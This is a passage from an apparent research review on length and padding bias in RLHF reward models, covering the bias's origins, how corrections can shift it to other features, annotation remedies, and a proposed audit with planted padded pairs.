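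They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting chatbot beat the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Results on the other two datasets were similarly close. The judges were language models, which may have favored length themselves. But length can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained chatbot won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the trained chatbot's. Training for length must have also changed the content, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

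Singhal and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on where reward model biases come from. They balanced the data so that the longer answer won about as often as it lost. The table shows the correlation between length and reward, and how often the reward model agreed with the recorded choices, before and after balancing.

| Dataset | What decided the winner | Correlation with length | Accuracy |
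|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | The prompt that produced the answer | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

Balancing the training data by length removed the correlation between length and reward on the two datasets with human choices, so the pretrained model can't have been the main source of the correlation in those datasets. But the balanced WebGPT model's accuracy also fell to barely above chance, either because length was most of what the model had learned or because balancing removed too much data.

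Balancing can also overcorrect. If the raters who care only about quality choose the longer answer 60% of the time, reaching an even split means discarding a third of the pairs that the longer answer won. Those raters had split evenly on pairs of equal quality, but the longer answer now wins only 40% of the equal-quality pairs that remain. A model trained on the balanced data would learn to penalize length, even though the raters never did.

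The RLCD results are harder to explain. A language model wrote the winning answers from prompts that asked for good answers and the losing ones from prompts that asked for bad answers, so no one chose between them. The reward model trained on these pairs still scored long answers higher, so a strong link between length and reward doesn't require biased raters. It is unclear why balancing hardly helped. The prompts may have produced winners that differed from losers in other ways that correlate with length, or the pretrained model may have contributed.

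Later work suggests that the effect of extra words on reward depends on how long the answer already is. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on human choices from HH-RLHF, where raters preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. Reward rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among the longest. This pattern could arise if the models used length as a sign of completeness, since a five-word answer is often incomplete and a 500-word one seldom is, or if they copied raters who liked detail and disliked rambling.

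### What reward models memorize

If raters generally prefer detailed answers but want one word in reply to a yes-or-no question, a reward model that copies their preferences accurately should learn both the rule and the exception. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that small reward models learn the general rule and treat the exceptions as isolated cases.

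They trained the same reward model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, on 25 overlapping selections of data from PRISM and did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair of answers was in 20 of the selections and absent from five. They then calculated

memorization = average probability of the rater's choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not

For example, if a model gives the rater's choice a 95% chance after training on that pair, but 40% when trained without it, the memorization score is 0.55. The model fits the pair without having learned a rule that predicts the rater's choice.

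The reward models tended to favor longer and more complex answers on pairs they hadn't seen, even when that was inappropriate. In PRISM, the pairs they ranked correctly only after training on them often had a very short preferred answer, sometimes a single word. The raters' choices gave evidence that shorter answers can be better, but the models learned those pairs without generalizing to others.

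In PRISM, however, the strongest influence apart from the size of the rater's preference was which chatbot had written each answer. The models learned to favor the style of the chatbots that people usually preferred, then often made mistakes on new pairs in which a less popular chatbot had given the better answer. This style is a shortcut because it can help predict the likely quality of an answer but doesn't make the answer good. In Community Alignment, where one chatbot wrote all the answers, the models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom came from a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or topics that would explain the models' worse performance.

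These results are associations, and the researchers didn't edit any answers to confirm them. The scores for single pairs are also noisy, because only five selections left out each pair. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions, but today's best reward models are far larger and may handle exceptions better.

Training on human choices can even weaken a reward model's preference for eloquence. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small reward model, one trained with human choices from HH-RLHF and an earlier one trained without them. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the features of each answer. Being eloquent was worth 1.40 points to the earlier model and 0.81 to the later one, while being harmless went from −0.85 points to 2.09. The earlier model's preference for eloquence could have come from pretraining or from the other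 preference data it was trained on, some of it human, but not from HH-RLHF.

The later model still disagreed with 26% of the raters' choices. Some of this disagreement probably reflects noise in the data. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the raters' choices only 34% of the time where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the raters, compared with 86% where both versions agreed with them.

### What the pretrained model contributes

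The best evidence that reward models inherit biases comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among ten leading models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

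To find out whether the preference data caused this, the researchers trained their own reward models on the same pairs with the same settings, changing only the starting model. The difference remained. It was largest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Before reward model training, the Llama and Gemma language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

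Training on more preference data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, which mostly closed at about 100,000 pairs, though reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Two reward models from other developers still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its biases too.

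This experiment shows that reward models can inherit preferences from their starting models. It provides little evidence about padding, because a one-word answer can't contain any. The closest evidence on formatting comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a reward model on data with no bold type and found that it still preferred bold 57.5% of the time. With 200 test answers, the margin of error is about seven points, so the bias could easily be very small. The three Skywork models all penalized padding despite having different starting models, which suggests that this bias came from the training data instead.

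Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, also found that the choice of data matters a great deal. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's pairs, then estimated how giving each pair more or less weight would change its results on a benchmark called RM-Bench. After retraining with new weights but no new pairs, they got these results:

| RM-Bench questions | Original accuracy | Accuracy with new weights |
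|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Correct answer is shorter or plainer | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The reward model became much less dependent on style, but no better at recognizing correct answers when style was equal. The researchers also chose the weights using RM-Bench itself, so part of the improvement may be specific to that test.

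The same weights reduced the bias in smaller and larger Gemma models, and to some extent in a Llama model. If the bias came from a quirk of one pretrained model, weights fitted to that model shouldn't work so well on others, so the pairs themselves must differ in how strongly they encourage a preference for style. But this result can't rule out inheritance either. Pretrained models learn from much of the same text, so they could all start with a similar preference for formatting, which the new weights would then counteract.

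### When a bias moves instead of disappearing

A model that loses one shortcut can switch to another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to maximize its score from a Skywork reward model, minus a deduction for every token in an answer. The table compares training with no deduction to training with the largest deduction, eight points per 100 tokens. Results for each are averaged over four runs.

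| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the chatbot more confident, less accurate on trivia and worse at telling when it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so checking only that and answer length would have missed the harm. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their pre-RLHF levels, which shows that the penalty caused them to change.

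Lamparth and colleagues think optimization pressure moved from length to confidence. Hedges take up words, and the reward models in *One Bias After Another* scored hedged answers lower, so dropping a hedge would raise the reward both by shortening the answer and by making it sound more confident. This explanation is convincing for the rise in confidence but less so for the 15-point fall in accuracy, which may also have happened because shorter answers gave the chatbot less room to reason. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

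The researchers also prove that an ordinary reward model benchmark, which scores a fixed collection of answers, can't detect this kind of failure. A chatbot in training writes its own answers, and the outcome depends on which features occur together in them.

Suppose developers remove a reward model's bonus for length, then use the model to train two chatbots. The first chatbot is equally confident in long and short answers, while the second hedges more in long ones. Training makes the first chatbot's answers shorter without changing their tone. It makes the second chatbot's answers both shorter and more confident, because its short answers were already the more confident ones. The reward model's benchmark score is the same in both cases because the benchmark contains no answers from either chatbot.

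In a simplified case, where the features follow bell curves and each adds a fixed amount to the reward, removing the length bonus has this effect:

change in average confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) × (length bonus) / β

The covariance is between length and confidence in the chatbot's answers before training. With both features measured in standard deviations, a bonus of 0.05 for shorter answers and a β of 0.1 make the answers half a standard deviation shorter. Confidence then rises by 0.2 standard deviations if its correlation with length is −0.4, stays the same if the correlation is zero, and falls if it is +0.4.

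The proof constructs four starting chatbots in a setting like this one, with the same reward model, correction and benchmark for all four. After training, the correction has worked cleanly for one chatbot, worked with a side effect for another, moved the bias in a third and overcorrected in the fourth. No calculation from the benchmark's answers could tell these cases apart, even with a perfect measure of each answer's quality. The proof doesn't show how often corrections fail, but it does mean that to check a correction, researchers have to train a chatbot with the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to pick the best of several drafts, and then measure features of the answers other than the corrected one. Even then, the bias could have moved to a feature that nobody measured.

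Even an average over the right answers can hide a failure. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that adjusts reward scores for length after training. Across all questions together, the absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, all four newer reward models ended up favoring shorter answers, and three of them did so more strongly than they had favored longer answers before the adjustment.

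The experiments on the origins of biases have the same weakness. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their data, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model may have started using confidence or formatting instead. In that case, removing the length bias would be weak evidence that the model had become a better judge.

### How well the evidence supports each origin

The best-supported explanation for length bias is that reward models learn to use length as a shortcut for judging quality. A reward model trained on RLCD, without any raters, scored longer answers higher. The models that Verhoeven and colleagues studied also favored longer answers on new pairs, even though they learned from raters who sometimes chose a single word. Longer answers usually do contain more, so this shortcut is almost unavoidable when quality is hard to judge.

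Reward models can learn raters' preferences. Movva and colleagues changed a reward model's behavior on safety questions by reversing a thousand votes about refusals, and in the experiment that planted a formatting bias, a few hundred consistent choices were enough. But nobody appears to have shown that a reward model learned to favor padding from human raters. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, raters preferred shorter answers while the reward models preferred longer ones, although few of those models' training pairs had human labels.

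It is well established that reward models inherit values from the pretrained models they start from, but whether they also inherit biases toward irrelevant content is mostly untested. Inheritance may matter most for LLM judges, which start from the same kind of pretrained model and may not have been trained on any preference data aimed at judging.

One experiment could separate biases copied from raters, shortcuts learned from the training pairs, and biases inherited from the pretrained model. Developers would take pairs in which some answers contain padding and collect choices from two groups of raters, one that sees the full answers and one that sees them with the padding removed. They would then train reward models on the full answers with each set of choices, starting from two or more pretrained models. A bias copied from raters would appear only with the first group's choices. A shortcut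 would appear with both sets and would weaken once the developers balanced the pairs. An inherited bias would differ between the pretrained models with either set, unless those models all shared it.

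## Annotation methods that might reduce the biases

Psychologists have tested several ways to stop irrelevant information from weakening judgments, but their participants judged people and companies, not AI answers. AI developers have tested ways to collect preferences for AI answers, but have rarely measured how those methods affect bias. Some popular ideas, such as checking whether raters understood an answer, seem to be untested.

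### Removing irrelevant parts before judging

Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, ran three experiments with 259 people in total. Telling people to distinguish relevant from irrelevant information did not reduce dilution. Dilution disappeared only when people removed the irrelevant items before making their judgment.

This is hard to reconcile with *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, in which a warning beforehand was enough. Perhaps a warning gives people a reason to distrust the material, while an instruction to sort it makes them study every item, including the useless ones.

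If Kemmelmeier's result applies to annotation, the tick box for irrelevant information in HelpSteer2 may do little to reduce dilution. A rater could tick it because of the Titanic sentence and still think less of the explanation about salt. The method that worked, applied to annotation, would have raters cross out the sentence and judge the rest. This takes longer, and it is often hard to tell which true statements are irrelevant, as Amatya and colleagues found with biographies.

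When raters judge answers with the padding struck out, their choices neither reward nor penalize it, so a reward model trained on those choices can't learn to penalize padding. Developers would have to record the deleted sentences and penalize them separately.

### Counts, and considering the opposite

Another remedy is to have people answer with counts, such as 8 companies out of 100, instead of probabilities, such as 8%. Counts make the arithmetic easier, so people might have more attention left to screen out irrelevant facts.

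*Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) tested this on auditors and auditing students in Norway. Participants estimated how likely it was that a client's managers were committing fraud, which happened in 1% of companies. They gave one estimate after reading three warning signs, such as unusual dealings with related companies, and another after reading three irrelevant facts.

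In the first experiment, with 108 people, irrelevant facts that flattered the company lowered the estimate by 25 percentage points among people who used probabilities and by 8 points among those who used counts. When the facts were neutral or unflattering, using counts instead of probabilities made no clear difference.

However, the first estimates were probably much too high. Bayes' rule gives about 8%, not counting the warning signs. The estimates were off by an average of 54 percentage points among people who used probabilities and 29 among those who used counts. Estimates based on counts therefore had less room to fall, and the irrelevant facts may even have made both groups' estimates more accurate.

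The second experiment used 110 people, most of them practicing auditors, and facts with a weaker connection to fraud. The average changes were tiny. After flattering facts, estimates rose by 0.9 points in the group using probabilities and fell by 0.5 in the group using counts, so only the counts group showed dilution, although it was expected to show less. Eilifsen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.006 for this difference, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.06. It would be easy to ask raters how many readers out of 100 would prefer an answer, but these results give no strong reason to expect less dilution.

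Considering the opposite has slightly better support. One experiment compared several ways of thinking about a judgment, and dilution disappeared only when people considered why the opposite might be true. It persisted when they tried to be unbiased or prepared to explain the judgment to others. But considering the opposite could also make people more cautious when they have only the relevant facts, which would remove the difference between judgments made with and without irrelevant facts but not make anyone more accurate. A rater could write down the best reason for choosing the other answer, which would take perhaps a minute per pair, but nobody appears to have tested this on AI answers.

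### Making raters explain themselves

Many annotation projects ask raters to give a written reason for each choice. Because "it was longer" is an embarrassing reason to give, this requirement might weaken the length heuristic. But it might also strengthen dilution, as expecting an interview did in Tetlock and Boettger's study.

Their second task, about a psychotherapy patient, produced the same pattern as the one about grades. Among people who expected an interview, irrelevant facts moved predictions from 2.55 points away from the middle of the scale to 0.45, a much larger drop than among people who expected none. The researchers also scored the complexity of participants' notes by how many interpretations the participants considered and how well they connected them. Among people who had read irrelevant facts, those with more complex notes made less extreme predictions (a correlation of −0.46).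 Expecting an interview apparently made people use more of what they had read without making them better at choosing what to use.

Evidence from professionals is mixed. According to Eilifsen and colleagues, two 1997 studies of auditors found that accountability made no difference to dilution. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, 2006) found that accountability affected both how often dilution occurred among internal auditors and how large it was. A US National Academies review concludes that accountability sometimes improves judgment, for example by making people attend to evidence against their own view, and sometimes makes them more distractible. The size of accountability's effect on grade predictions is especially doubtful because Highhouse and colleagues found no dilution that it could magnify.

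The raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment had to justify their choices, and they leaned towards shorter answers. But all of them wrote reasons, so we don't know what they would have chosen without having to. A trial could randomly assign raters to write a reason or not. Researchers should also read the reasons, because a rater who writes that the Titanic sentence "adds historical context" is treating an irrelevant detail as relevant, as Tetlock and Boettger's students did with Robert's tennis.

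One of the 1997 studies of auditors also found that time pressure reduced dilution. But raters in a hurry probably rely more on length, so a deadline could reduce dilution and increase length bias.

### Ratings and rankings

Raters can score each answer alone or compare two side by side. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of answers. One group of 13 people scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 chose between the two answers or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of those judgments.

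The two methods disagreed on about 59% of the pairs. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and in only 14% did they pick opposite winners. Raters also disagree with each other within a single method. When a fourth person compared the same two answers, their choice matched the majority only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

It is unclear whether rating or ranking is less biased. In the rankings, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and higher-rated answers weren't consistently longer. Because neither method showed a preference for length, the study can't show that one method reduces it. The answers also left little room for padding, because they all came from one small model and the researchers capped them at 128 tokens. Bansal and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean people have no general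 preference for longer answers.

The study's summary says that people rated informative, densely written answers higher when scoring them alone, but cared more about accuracy when comparing answers. But in the main text's example, raters chose the dense answer in a comparison and marked it down when they scored it alone. There are too few explanations to tell which pattern is typical.

A better hint comes from Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis, in which irrelevant neuroscience had a stronger effect when the same people judged material with and without it. This slightly favors scoring answers one at a time. However, that method left 41% of human pairs tied, compared with 31% when people chose directly, and tied pairs don't show which answer a reward model should score higher.

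### Guidelines and rubrics

An instruction not to reward padding is easy to add, and some published guidelines include one, but others don't. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes criteria for a Chinese chatbot that cover accuracy, valuable information, logical consistency and safety, but not length. Under these criteria, raters should also consider an answer unhelpful if it lacks fluency. This makes sense for garbled grammar, but it may also encourage raters to reward an answer for reading smoothly.

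Examples in guidelines can accidentally encourage padding. Bansal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and their human raters the same guidelines, which covered accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The prompt for GPT-3.5 illustrates a high score with an answer to "What is a lakehouse?" that defines the word, then lists seven leisure activities. Most of that list would fail the removal test. Another example loses marks partly because it gives no explanations. A rater who learned from these two examples would reasonably conclude that adding content makes an answer better.

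*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the closest thing to a trial of rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. The same annotators labeled three sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers used each set to improve the same reward model:

| What annotators had | Gain in the reward model's score (points) |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 0.4 |
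| Also notes on the task, the desired qualities and how to judge them | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and advanced language models | 3.2 |

Before the trial, reward models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of one another. The extra 0.7 points from the notes are therefore barely distinguishable from differences between the sets, but the extra 2.1 points from the tools are more convincing.

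The trial measured general performance, not bias. Letting annotators look things up should help them catch fluent but false answers, since people in the earlier experiments often lacked the knowledge to do so. It is less likely to help with the Titanic sentence, which is true. Annotators who consult a language model may also adopt its preferences. A reward model from the same series, Skywork-V2-8B, still rewarded "Hope this helps!" and extra blank space, so careful annotation evidently doesn't remove every bias.

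### Separate scores and comprehension checks

Instead of one overall choice, raters can score correctness, coherence and verbosity separately, as they did for HelpSteer2. Developers can then decide how much each score should count:

reward = a × correctness + b × coherence + c × verbosity

Setting c to zero removes the direct reward for length. But a rater who is impressed by a long answer may also score it higher for correctness, which would bring the bias back through the correctness term, a. The experiment by Wood and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because longer wording changed uninformed students' opinions without changing their ratings of the arguments. Separate scores cost more because raters make several judgments per answer. A fair trial would collect both separate scores and overall choices for pairs that differ only in padding.

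None of this addresses seductive details, which readers may enjoy even if they learn less. The obvious remedy is a comprehension check, a question readers can answer only if they understood the explanation, such as the earlier question about salting a road on a very cold night.

Comprehension checks remain a proposal. Someone who reads both versions can't show which one taught them more, so each version needs its own readers. A team would need about 145 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.33 standard deviations, the average in the 2020 meta-analysis. It would need about 615 per version to detect the 0.16 found in 2026. Developers could use these checks to learn which kinds of aside do harm, but running them on every pair would be too expensive.

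### Balancing the length of winners and losers

Length balancing adjusts the data after raters have voted. Hou and colleagues started with about 222,000 comparisons and grouped them by the difference in length between the two answers. Within each group, they evened out how often the longer and shorter answers won. For example, if the answers in one group differ by 100 to 150 tokens and the longer one won 6,000 of 10,000 comparisons, dropping 2,000 of those wins would balance the group but discard a fifth of its data.

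Grouping pairs by length difference matters because a dataset can be balanced overall even if the longer answer wins most pairs with a large difference and loses most pairs with a small one. A reward model could learn that pattern.

Hou and colleagues didn't train a version without balancing, so their results don't show whether balancing helped. The larger of their two chatbots' answers grew from an average of 306 tokens to 380 with standard reinforcement learning and 411 with DPO. The smaller chatbot's answers shrank from 255 tokens to 237 with reinforcement learning but grew to 428 with DPO. Answers might have grown even more without balancing, and some of the growth may have been useful.

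Balancing can also remove a legitimate preference. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which balancing lowered a reward model's accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators wanted a longer answer. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balanced sampling with a length penalty and models the reward as quality plus length. If the balanced data already discourage length, adding a penalty could worsen overcorrection.

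Developers could instead match the answers' lengths before raters see them. Length then can't influence the choice, and no votes are wasted. But a reward model trained only on matched pairs learns nothing about length, so a few unmatched pairs could have a disproportionate effect, as a few formatted pairs did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

### Estimating each rater's bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, estimate raters' biases instead of trying to prevent them. A developer names a feature, such as being much longer than the other answer, and the method gives each rater a bias coefficient θ for it:

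P(rater chooses A) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + θ × (feature of A − feature of B))

The feature is 1 if an answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. When a rater with a high θ picks the long answer, the formula attributes part of that choice to the rater's taste, so the chatbot learns less from it. The chatbot learns more when the same rater picks the short answer.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone can't reveal the whole bias. Votes show how much more one rater favors length than another, but not how much of that preference all raters share. If every rater's bias toward length, θ, rises by 0.5 and the reward for length falls by 0.5, the predicted votes stay the same. Votes therefore can't distinguish raters who all like padding from unbiased raters judging answers that padding improves. By default, the method keeps the chatbot's tendency to show the feature close to its level before training,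 which assumes that level was about right.

The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgments from 227 people. An answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer, and raters chose the long answer about 73% of the time. The table compares ordinary DPO, the new method (BA-DPO) and R-DPO, an earlier correction for length. The "gap" is how much better a chatbot's learned preferences predict votes on pairs with a long answer than on other pairs.

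| Training | Small model: tokens | Gap | Larger model: tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, one θ for everyone | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| BA-DPO, separate θ for each rater | 335 | 0.001 | 347 | 0.046 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening. R-DPO removed more, but its negative gap suggests overcorrection. At its published strength, R-DPO cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens and raised the share that used Markdown from 58% to 70%, another case of a bias moving to a different feature. The gap is an imperfect guide because votes may be easier to predict when one answer is much longer for good reasons.

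Using one θ for all raters worked about as well as using a separate θ for each, so developers don't need to know who cast each vote. Separate estimates are still useful for finding raters who need more training. In a test with 60 simulated raters, these estimates correlated at 0.95 or higher with the raters' true biases. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as personal data.

The method needs no new votes, but it corrects only for features that developers name and software can detect, such as length. It can't correct for irrelevant content unless somebody marks it.

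### An audit with planted pairs

A data team could measure the shared bias by planting pairs of answers that are identical except for one irrelevant sentence. If the sentence adds nothing, the two answers are equally good, so any consistent preference between them is bias. With ordinary pairs, the team has only the votes to judge whether the answers are equally good.

The team would start with several hundred good answers on varied topics and write a different aside for each, since results from a few items can mislead. A separate group would apply the removal test, and the team would keep an aside only if at least 80% of the group agreed that deleting it would lose nothing. The team would then pair each original answer with its padded version, mix the pairs into the raters' ordinary work with the padded version randomly on the left or right, and ask raters to pick one.

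If raters chose the padded answer 54% of the time, the bias coefficient would be ln(0.54/0.46), or 0.16. Detecting this, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% threshold for significance, takes about 1,225 independent judgments:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46)) / 0.04)² ≈ 1,225

With that many, the 95% interval for the coefficient would run from about 0.05 to 0.27, equivalent to choosing the padded answer 51% to 57% of the time.

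Judgments by the same rater aren't independent, because someone who likes asides will choose them repeatedly. If each rater judges m pairs and two judgments by one rater have a correlation of ρ, the team needs 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many judgments as it would if they were all independent. With 35 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, it needs 2.7 times as many.

Raters may also notice that two answers are nearly identical and realize they are being tested. To hide the test, the team could show some raters the padded version against an unrelated answer, show other raters the plain version against that same answer, and compare the win rates. It could test for dilution by adding the same aside to a good answer and a bad one. The table gives the number of judgments for each test. The costs use the rate Bansal and colleagues paid, about $1,000 for 6,000 judgments of short answers.

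| What the team wants to detect | Judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choose the padded twin 54% of the time, not 50% | 1,225 | $200 |
| The same, with 35 pairs per rater | 3,300 | $550 |
| An aside raises the win rate against a rival from 50% to 54% | 4,900 | $820 |
| An aside in both answers lowers the better one's win rate from 75% to 71% | 3,900 | $640 |

The last two rows assume independent judgments. Using longer answers, hiring expert raters, and writing and checking the asides would each add a lot to the cost. At $18 an hour, the rate per judgment pays for about half a minute of work, which may be too little for careful reading.

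The team could use the same pairs to test any of the remedies above. For example, it could give a randomly chosen half of the raters a guideline about padding, or have them strike out irrelevant sentences first, and see whether the coefficient falls. It should include some pairs in which the extra sentence is useful, because a guideline could also lower the coefficient by making raters reject every addition, even useful ones.

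The team should also run its reward model on the planted pairs, convert the score differences to probabilities and average them. If the raters and the reward model both favor the padded answers to a similar degree, changing the annotation might help. But if raters choose the padded answer half the time and the reward model still favors it, better annotation can't remove the bias, because it arose in training. The team would then have to change the training pairs, the starting model or the reward itself.
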